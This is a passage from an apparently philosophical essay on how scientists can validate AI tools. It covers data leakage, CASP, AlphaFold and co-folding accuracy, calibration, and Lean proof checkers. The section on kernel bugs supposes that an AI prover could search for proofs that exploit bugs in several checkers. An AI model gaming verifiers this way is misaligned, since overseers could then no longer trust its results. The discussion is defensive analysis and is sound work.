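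- The model uses information that it shouldn't have, such as a stand-in for the answer. A model that predicts cancer from medical records will look very good if the records mention chemotherapy.
- The test cases differ from the cases that the scientific claim is about.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The latest version of the list, published in May 2024 on the project's Princeton University website, has 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes only errors that somebody has looked for and found, so the total is a poor measure of how common leakage is. The rates in individual surveys are more worrying. One survey of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

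Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four prominent papers that claimed complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not do substantively better. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. The referees who accepted those papers were therefore not necessarily careless.

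Information leakage remains a problem. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. At least 61 of them had leakage. The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in those without. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

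Large pretrained models make leakage harder to rule out. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* warns that a protein model's original training data may have included relatives of the test cases, and that outsiders often can't reconstruct what those data were. General-purpose language models raise the same worry. Ouyang reports in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models recently beat the best automated methods of the 1990s and 2000s on structure-prediction problems from that time. But the answers to those problems have been public for decades. Ouyang ran tests with stronger controls on a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and concluded that the models were recalling structures rather than working them out.

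### Blind tests

The safest way to keep the answers out of the training data is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. Structural biologists have done this every two years since 1994 in a competition called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers publish the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve. Predictors submit their models, and assessors later compare these with the measured structures. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) released its sequences between May and August 2026, and more than 100 research centres submitted tens of thousands of models.

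A good result in CASP is stronger evidence than the same result on held-out data, because the predictors can't train on answers that don't exist yet, keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test, or quietly leave out the proteins they got wrong. This partly answers Duede's complaint that nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away.

AlphaFold 2 became well known in the 14th round of CASP, in 2020. Until then, assessors had separated proteins that had a known relative to copy from those that did not. They dropped the division in the next round because AlphaFold 2 had done so well, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), and most of the best groups in that round used AlphaFold 2 in some way. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reported that predictors in the 16th round had not missed any folds. It called the prediction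 of single-domain folds nearly solved, but said that predictors still struggled with, for example, shape changes that one protein chain causes in another.

The first results of the 17th round came out at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects from their outputs.

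First place in CASP, the protein structure prediction competition, only shows that a system did better than its competitors. A biologist also needs to know how large the system's errors are, and whether her protein is like the ones in the competition. CASP can only use proteins that experimenters chose to study and whose structures they managed to determine, and these may well be easier to predict than the rest.

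At a meeting of laureates in Lindau, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, recommended similar tests for AI tools in general (Mihai, 2026, *AI Is Changing Science*). He said that users need to know what was in the training set, what the developers held out, and whether the test data resembled the problems scientists would use the tool for. He also wanted tests on data from after the training, because people train models on past data and then use them on later problems.

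### AlphaFold 2 against the crystals

Someone designing a drug needs a protein model with particular atoms in the right place, not just the right overall fold. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) checked how well AlphaFold 2 met this need. Most evaluations compare a prediction with the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which a crystallographer makes by fitting atoms into a map of where the electrons in the crystal are. Because that fit can be wrong in places, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with 102 good maps made without using the finished structures. AlphaFold predictions had helped to make the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

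The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.86 for the finished structures. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or had whole sections of the protein in the wrong position relative to each other. Correcting for this raised the average only to 0.67.

Crystals of the same protein also differ, depending on how the molecules pack together. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared pairs of measured structures with the same components in different crystal forms. In the parts of the predictions with very high confidence, a typical backbone atom was 0.6 ångströms (Å) from its measured position, compared with 0.3 Å between the paired crystals. Both figures are small, since a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. But about 10% of the atoms in these parts of the predictions were more than 2 Å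 from their measured positions.

The side chains, which stick out from the backbone and play a large part in binding drugs, were less accurate. Among residues (the units of the protein chain) with at least moderately high confidence, 7% had side chains that clearly conflicted with the map, compared with 2% for the paired crystals. Of the residues that matter most to biologists, the 733 that the original papers had discussed by name, 7% also conflicted with the map.

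Even a 7% error rate per side chain can make an error somewhere in the pocket likely. Suppose 15 side chains line the biologist's pocket and each has a 7% chance of being clearly wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.93¹⁵, or about 66%. For a measured structure from a different crystal form, with a 2% chance for each side chain, it would be about 26%. The real figures are probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but the prediction would still be much riskier to use than the measured structure.

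Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment. This advice seems right for side chains, but perhaps too cautious for the overall fold. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, unlike AlphaFold 2, predict a protein together with the molecules that bind to it, which is much closer to what biologists want.

### The Mac1 test

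Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested three of these "co-folding" programs: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2. Mac1 is part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19, and a possible target for antiviral drugs. While looking for such drugs, the team had measured the structures of about 1,000 small molecules bound to Mac1. They tested the programs on 551 of these molecules whose structures had never been public, and 489 of those structures were clear enough to judge a prediction by. They kept the structures private during peer review so that nobody could train a new model on them.

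The programs received the protein's sequence and each molecule's chemical formula, and had to predict the molecule's pose, meaning its position and shape when bound. For comparison, the team also used DOCK3.7, a traditional docking program that tries many poses in a fixed protein structure and scores them with approximate physics. DOCK3.7 had the advantage of starting from a measured structure of Mac1. A pose counted as correct if it was within 2 Å of the measured one by root-mean-square deviation, the square root of the average squared distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions.

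AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for docking. With 489 cases, chance alone could have moved the 70% by about four percentage points either way. The people running the programs already had the answers, so this was not quite a blind test like CASP. But they hadn't developed the programs, and the structures can't have been in the training data.

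The training data did include related structures, though, since up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were public before the programs' training cutoffs. Kim and colleagues measured how similar each test molecule was to the closest one available for training, and found that this similarity was not meaningfully related to AlphaFold 3's error. The program placed even some quite dissimilar molecules within 1 Å. This is good evidence that AlphaFold 3 wasn't just copying the pose of a near-identical molecule.

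However, all the test molecules bind to the same site on the same protein. If the programs learned something about that site from earlier Mac1 structures, every test case benefited, and comparing the cases can't show by how much. Most of the molecules also belong to four chemical families. Kim and colleagues accept that these factors may have inflated the success rates. The rate would probably be lower than 70% for a protein without earlier structures to learn from.

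The programs were much worse at predicting how Mac1 itself changes shape when some molecules bind. In the "twisted" state a small piece of the backbone flips over, and in the "open" state a loop moves by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted the twisted state for 4 of the 19 molecules that cause it, and also for 8 molecules that don't. It predicted none of the 20 open states. Kim and colleagues note that contacts between neighbouring proteins in the crystal may partly stabilise these shapes. If so, the misses would count slightly less against the programs.

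AlphaFold 3 often got the molecule's pose right even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues suspect that the programs rely on familiar patterns of contact between molecule and protein rather than modelling the physics. They called this interpretation "somewhat unsettling" in their reply to the reviewers of the preprint, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*. It may not matter to a chemist who only wants the pose, but the biologist wants to know whether her pocket is there, and she can't learn that from the 70% figure.

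The team also tried the programs on a different job, which was to tell molecules that bind from molecules that don't. They used 2,340 molecules that earlier projects had tested against three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were little help, while docking gave the real binder the better score in between 71% and 79% of pairs. Docking had picked these molecules in the first place, which may have helped it. AlphaFold 3's results on all these tasks were:

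| Task | AlphaFold 3's result |
|---|---|
| Put the molecule in the right part of the Mac1 site | 92% of 489 |
| Get the pose right to within 2 Å | about 70% |
| Predict the twisted state | 4 of 19 |
| Predict the open state | 0 of 20 |
| Score a binder above a non-binder (three other proteins) | 60.5%, 56.1% and 46.4% of pairs |

AlphaFold 3 is therefore more reliable at some tasks than others, and anyone who asks how reliable it is has to specify the task. This is the generality problem in practice. As with the rare tumours, the overall figure can hide the failure, because only 39 of the molecules cause a twisted or open state.

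AlphaFold 3 may still predict an open state occasionally, despite scoring 0 of 20. If its true success rate were 14%, it would miss 20 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate *p* is therefore about 14%, the solution of (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05.

That calculation treats the 20 cases as independent, but they probably aren't, because they all involve the same loop in the same protein. AlphaFold 3 may have made one mistake 20 times. If another molecule opens this loop, a researcher should expect AlphaFold 3 to miss the opening. For a loop in a different protein, the 20 cases are closer to a single observation, so the true success rate could be much higher than 14%.

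### Confidence scores

A tool that is right 70% of the time is more useful if researchers can tell which outputs are wrong. AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for this purpose. The score is a learned estimate of error, produced by a part of the network that the developers trained on known structures to predict how well the distances between neighbouring atoms in AlphaFold's output would match the real ones.

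Rathkopf's main text instead describes pLDDT as a measure of how closely several predictions of the same protein agree, although one of his footnotes describes it correctly. The difference matters because repeated predictions can all agree on the same wrong structure, whereas a learned estimate can go wrong when a protein is unlike the ones it was trained on.

Terwilliger and colleagues worked out what AlphaFold 2's scores meant in practice by comparing backbone atoms with the measured structures:

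| pLDDT | Median error | Share of atoms off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The scores are informative, since the errors grow steadily as the score falls. But a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right, and a user needs a table like this to convert it into a probability. Converting scores this way is called calibration. Probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the predictions are right. For example, about 70% of the predictions given a 70% chance should be right.

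Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, turn scores for the places where proteins touch each other into probabilities that a prediction is good. They use isotonic regression, which fits a curve to the success rates of past predictions and never lets the curve fall as the score rises. For example, if 200 past predictions had scores near 0.75 and 120 of them were good, a new prediction with that score would get a probability of about 60%.

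Calibration alone doesn't show that a tool can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Someone who gave every AlphaFold 3 pose in the Mac1 test a 70% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated, but couldn't tell the good poses from the bad ones. AlphaFold 3's own scores did better, ranking the correct pose higher in about 76% of pairs made up of a correct and an incorrect pose. But an incorrect pose could still score high. All the programs misplaced one fairly large and flexible molecule, and AlphaFold 3 gave its pose a score of 86.

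A tool can also be informative but badly calibrated. Boltz-2 predicts how strongly a molecule binds, and its predictions for the 202 Mac1 molecules with full measurements had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured values. But they were off by about 1.6 kilocalories per mole on average, mostly because they overestimated potency. Predicting the same average value for every molecule would have given an error of only 0.93. Kim and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.7 by correcting the predictions with a straight line. They fitted the line to the same 202 molecules, so a similar correction for another protein would require measuring some molecules first.

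General-purpose AI agents seem to be much worse than AlphaFold at spotting their own mistakes. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents on predicting protein structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They did barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

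### Errors that researchers can anticipate

Rathkopf thinks that scores like these answer the common worry that generative models will inevitably "hallucinate", or produce errors that look plausible. AlphaFold 3's developers said that it may invent structure in parts of a protein that have none. Some computer scientists define a hallucination as an output unlike anything in the training data, and propose throwing such outputs away. Rathkopf objects that a real discovery may also be unlike anything in the training data.

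He suggests worrying about a narrower class of errors, which he calls corrosive hallucinations. An error belongs to this class only if it changes what researchers go on to conclude or do, it isn't a deliberate simplification (such as treating gas molecules as points), and researchers have no method for working out when it is more likely to happen. With such a method, they can avoid the risky cases or put less weight on them, so the tool can still be useful despite its mistakes.

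His other example is GenCast, whose confidence signal does come from agreement between samples. It produces many forecasts from slightly different random starting points, and where they disagree, forecasters know to be careful. In tests, the disagreement was about as large as the actual error for forecasts over a range of times ahead.

This standard is sensible and close to how scientists treat ordinary instruments. It also means that an error can stop being corrosive without any change to the tool. Before the Mac1 test, a chemist might not have known that AlphaFold 3 would miss the open state. Now she knows, and can measure the structure whenever she suspects that the loop has moved. Good validation therefore shows where a tool's errors are as well as how accurate it is overall.

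Rathkopf is too optimistic when he says that confidence scores license scientists to take high-scoring outputs seriously as candidates for belief, because whether they do depends on the belief. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that someone comparing distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, can tolerate a typical error of about 1 Å. The same error could ruin the design of a drug. And if 10% of the atoms predicted with the highest confidence are off by more than 2 Å, a researcher can expect some to be wrong but can't tell which ones from their scores.

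### What validation can't reach

Weather forecasters find out within two weeks whether a GenCast forecast was right, and they get new results every day. Most fields can't check predictions this quickly or this often. Nobody will ever measure most of the structures in AlphaFold's database, and some proteins have no single correct structure to measure. AlphaFold 2 gave very high confidence scores to only 36% of the residues in human proteins, and many of the others probably belong to regions without a fixed shape. Observations to test a climate model's predictions for 2100 will come too late to inform decisions made now.

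When researchers can't check a tool's output, they have to extrapolate from cases they can check, which are often easier. Even a successful check may only apply under the conditions of the experiment. A protein in a crystal can have a different shape from the same protein in a cell, so a prediction that matches the crystal could still mislead someone designing a drug.

Test results also go out of date when developers change the tool. A newer model can do worse than an older one. Boltz-2, for example, was trained on more recent data than AlphaFold 3 but did worse on the Mac1 poses. A laboratory can keep using the tested version of a model it has downloaded, but it can't do this if a company runs the model on its own servers and updates it at will.

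The laboratory could rerun a set of its own test cases after each update, but a small set will detect only large changes in accuracy. With 50 cases, a score of 42 would be unsurprising whether the true accuracy was 90% or 80%. Public test sets become less useful over time because new models may have been trained on them. The Mac1 structures, for example, are now in the Protein Data Bank, where developers can use them to train the next generation of models.

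Human scientists rarely have such an extensive track record. Hardly any crystallographer has had 489 pieces of work marked against known answers by a fixed rule. AlphaFold 3's record is also useful to far more people, because the same version behaves in much the same way in every laboratory, while a crystallographer's record is evidence about only one person.

People still have good reason to generalize further from a crystallographer's record than from an AI tool's. They know roughly what his skill involves, so they can guess which new problems it will help with. If part of his map is blurred, he can say that he doesn't know where the loop goes, and colleagues can look at the map themselves. Scientists as a group can also be well calibrated about each other's work, as they were when they bet on Camerer's replications. A careful crystallographer is unlikely to become careless in a few days,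 whereas a company can replace a model overnight under the same name.

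## Proofs and other results that can be checked without trusting their source

If a program gives 83 × 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, and it doesn't matter whether the program was well tested or just guessing. Mathematicians can now check very long proofs in nearly the same way, using software called a proof assistant. By contrast, a laboratory that relies on a model because of its record has to worry when a company changes the model.

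### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant and programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs. A statement in Lean is a type, meaning a specification of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying this function to a proof of A gives a proof of B. To check this step, a program only has to confirm that the function's input was a proof of exactly A. A long proof consists of many such steps.

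People and AI models rarely write out every step of a proof in Lean. They write shorter instructions, which a part of Lean called the elaborator expands into a full proof. A separate and much smaller program, the kernel, accepts the full proof only if every step follows the rules. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls the elaborator "untrusted by design". The kernel should reject any faulty proof the elaborator builds. The proof's author, who could be dishonest or a language model, doesn't have to be trusted either, and nobody else has to understand the author's reasoning.

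### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeta function. For numbers *s* above 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part ½, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

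The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone working full-time about 24 years to read at ten seconds a line. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. One checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

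On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he checked both versions. Six kernels accepted the shorter one.

Nobody can follow how Claude came up with its part of the argument, but the case for the proof doesn't depend on where the argument came from. Koskinen's objection to opaque tools therefore doesn't apply to the model, which isn't part of the evidence. The checkers are part of the evidence, and no person could follow one of them through the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the result depends on, so the run is essentially opaque in Humphreys's terms. But people understand the checker's program and the rules it applies, and they can answer for the checker, as Koskinen requires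 for an instrument.

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's draft of a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been studying it for months, and Vakil wrote that he had "great faith in Brian's judgement". As in the situation Hardwig described, a reader's reasons for accepting this proof are about a person, whereas someone who accepts the Lean proof doesn't need an opinion of Alpöge's judgement.

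### What people still have to trust

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. It would be worse if someone mistyped the condition on *n* so that no number satisfied it. The statement would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

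Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short: for every complex number *s*, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½. (Zeta is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input.) Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so they can't have shaped it to suit Alpöge. In the same project they proved a classic theorem about prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if their definitions had been badly wrong. After the release, two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.

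Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition in the theorem's list of groups described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it let in groups that don't belong.

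Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, and according to the Xena post, 290 of the theorems in it came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

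A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements it assumes without proof, which Lean can list. Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, such as the axiom that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection. If he had left a gap, it would have appeared on the list as an extra assumption. Authors can also assume published theorems openly. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends Alpöge and Claude's method to more functions, but Lean has checked only that the new theorems follow from three results in the literature. If one of those results had a mistake that its referees missed, the Lean code would still compile.

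The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel wrongly accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of the proof. Nanoda did check that part, but the part happened to contain an expression that an unrelated bug in nanoda let through. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after somebody reported the problem.

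Two checkers that rarely fail, and fail independently, will almost never fail together by accident. But this doesn't hold if the prover can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both, so the prover's honesty matters unless at least one checker is sound. Kumar believes the overlap was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

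Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that a search with help from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This weakens Paulson's objection, although the mistakes were found in a deliberate search and not in a proof that anyone was relying on.

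A better protection is a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche. Claude wrote it under Breitner's supervision, and also wrote a proof that whatever it accepts is true in a model built from set theory. The proof has to assume that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

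Claude therefore helped to write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, one of the programs that accepted it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, and other people had independently written checkers such as nanoda.

Errors could still come from the compiler, which turns a checker's code into something a machine can run, or from the hardware. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against compiler bugs, since the same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. A memory fault could corrupt one run, but it is hard to see how it could corrupt runs on dozens of machines in the same way. Checkers can also decline a proof they can't handle. Sutherland found that the con-leche and con-ron versions supplied with Lean declined Alpöge's proof because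 they didn't support one construction in it, and a newer con-leche then accepted it.

All of this still leaves some room for error, but much less than ordinary refereeing does.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Philosophers had a similar argument about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and having a computer check them all, which took over a thousand hours. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, meaning read it through and see that it works, so mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on an experiment. Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes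 it a proof.

Tymoczko was right that belief in the theorem depends on facts about computers, just as belief in a long human proof depends on facts about referees, who get tired and skip steps. In 1981 a student found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's work that people had checked by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in Coq, another proof assistant, which removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem was true.

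That didn't satisfy everyone, because many mathematicians wanted to know why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston thought the unease about Appel and Haken's proof came mostly from this wish to understand, not from doubt about whether the theorem was true.

People understand the outline of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much better than its core. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together*, an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two easier steps. The estimate bounds the size of certain sums over the primes. The first easier step shows that if the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, these sums would exceed the bound somewhere, so there is no such zero. The second step uses the fact that nontrivial zeros off the line at ½ come in pairs mirrored across it, so there are none with real part below ½ either.

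Lean's check establishes that the estimate holds but does not explain why. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working guide, written with several AI models, which reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A mathematician who reads it can see why the inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, but for now has to accept the inequality itself because Lean's kernel accepted it. That is enough for anyone who only wants to use the result, such as the many mathematicians whose papers begin by assuming it. Extending the method, as Axiom Math did nine days after the release, requires a person or a model to understand how it works.

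People who want to understand a theorem usually read the paper, not the Lean code, and the two can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

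They also found mismatches in a much more important case, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the lemma is false, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. But a reader who wants to reuse the lemma has only the usual reasons to believe it, such as having worked through the argument.

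### Results that are hard to find and easy to test

Some results are easy to check without a proof assistant. Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can confirm by hand.

Some attacks on cryptography can also be checked without trusting whoever reports them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The owner signs with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with a public one. A sceptic can test the attack by generating a pair of keys and handing over only the public key. If the attacker's program returns a key that produces valid signatures, the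 attack works. On HAWK-256, a version set as a challenge, the attack takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

Anthropic's other attack is harder to test. It targets AES, the most widely used cipher, in a form weakened from the usual ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than an earlier attack, but the attacker would need the encrypted versions of an impractical number of chosen messages. Since nobody can run the whole attack, cryptographers have to check the reasoning behind it, as they would for any other paper.

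Tests of this kind also can't show that a scheme is strong, only that it is weak. Cryptographers mostly trust a cipher because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, which is a track record like any other. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was building such a record when Claude found the weakness.

### When the answer key is wrong

Many tests of AI tools compare the tools' answers with those of experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. One is to calculate how often axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, would turn into light inside a solid. The evaluators asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess, and compared them with the specialists' answers.

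OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The one it missed asked for the differential equation behind a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Astra at first seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the evaluators checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

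The answers in this test were easy to compare but not easy to check. Multiplying 83 by 97 tests the factorisation itself, whereas comparing two figures for the axion rate shows only whether the model and the specialist agree. If they don't, somebody has to redo a calculation that typically takes an expert up to a day. If the evaluators had trusted the answer key, they would have counted some of the model's correct answers as mistakes.

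The corrections also came from disagreements. If a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Shared mistakes are probably rare with numbers that are so hard to guess, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes such mistakes a bit more likely.

Even a correct number doesn't show that the derivation behind it is sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI in theoretical physics, makes this point about analytical arguments in general. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, cite studies in which models reached correct answers through incorrect steps. Such errors matter little to someone who needs only that one number, but a lot to someone who wants to reuse the derivation for a different solid.

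### Claims about the world

Cornelio and colleagues doubt that Lean-style proof checking can spread to most of science. Natural scientists have no agreed set of axioms, and quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity don't fit together. Translating an informal scientific claim into a formal one can also introduce errors. Cornelio and colleagues are more hopeful about systems such as AI-Descartes, which looks for formulas that fit the data and then uses a theorem prover to test whether each one follows from accepted theory. So far this approach works only for certain problems in the physical sciences.

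Agreed axioms would solve only part of the problem, because a proof shows what follows from its premises, not whether they are true. Suppose someone wrote down all the relevant physics and proved in Lean that an enzyme with a certain sequence has a pocket in certain surroundings. A biologist would still need evidence that the physics was right and that her enzyme was in those surroundings. To get that evidence, she would have to compare predictions with measurements, and the measurements can be wrong too.

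In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams claimed to have confirmed that gravity reddens starlight by the amount general relativity predicts. Cornelio and colleagues point out that both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed. A proof assistant could have confirmed that the predicted figure followed from the assumptions, but later experiments were needed to correct the mistake.

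## Robustness: stability under change and agreement between methods

Physicists no longer rely on Adams's measurement as evidence that gravity reddens light, because very different experiments, some with gamma rays in a tower and others with atomic clocks on rockets, have since given the same result. Philosophers of science call a conclusion robust when independent methods agree on it in this way. Engineers more often call a single tool robust when it keeps working as conditions change. Agreement between methods is a reason to believe their conclusion, though two tools can agree because they make the same mistakes. Stability is a reason to expect a tool to keep behaving as it has, but a stable tool can still be wrong.

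### Stable over which changes?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define the robustness of machine-learning models in terms of four things. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy. The *modifier* is whatever changes, such as the make of scanner. The *domain* is the set of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is the largest acceptable movement in the target. The target is robust if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. With performance, people usually mind only if it falls, so the condition becomes

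P(normal) − P(*m*) ≤ *a*, for every change *m* in the domain,

where P is the performance and *a* is the tolerance.

Suppose the tumour classifier finds 80% of tumours on scans from the hospital where its developers trained it, and 78%, 76% and 61% on scans from three other makes of scanner. If a drop of up to five percentage points is acceptable, the classifier is robust across the first two makes but not the third. If the developers say only that it is "robust", the research group can't tell whether that covers the third make, or whether to use the classifier on an archive that includes scans from it.

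Many failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye images for diabetic damage. In clinics in Thailand, it couldn't grade many images because the lighting was poor. An attacker can also change an image deliberately, adding noise that no human would notice so that a classifier labels a harmless mole as cancer. Random noise is a poor test for this, because an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage.

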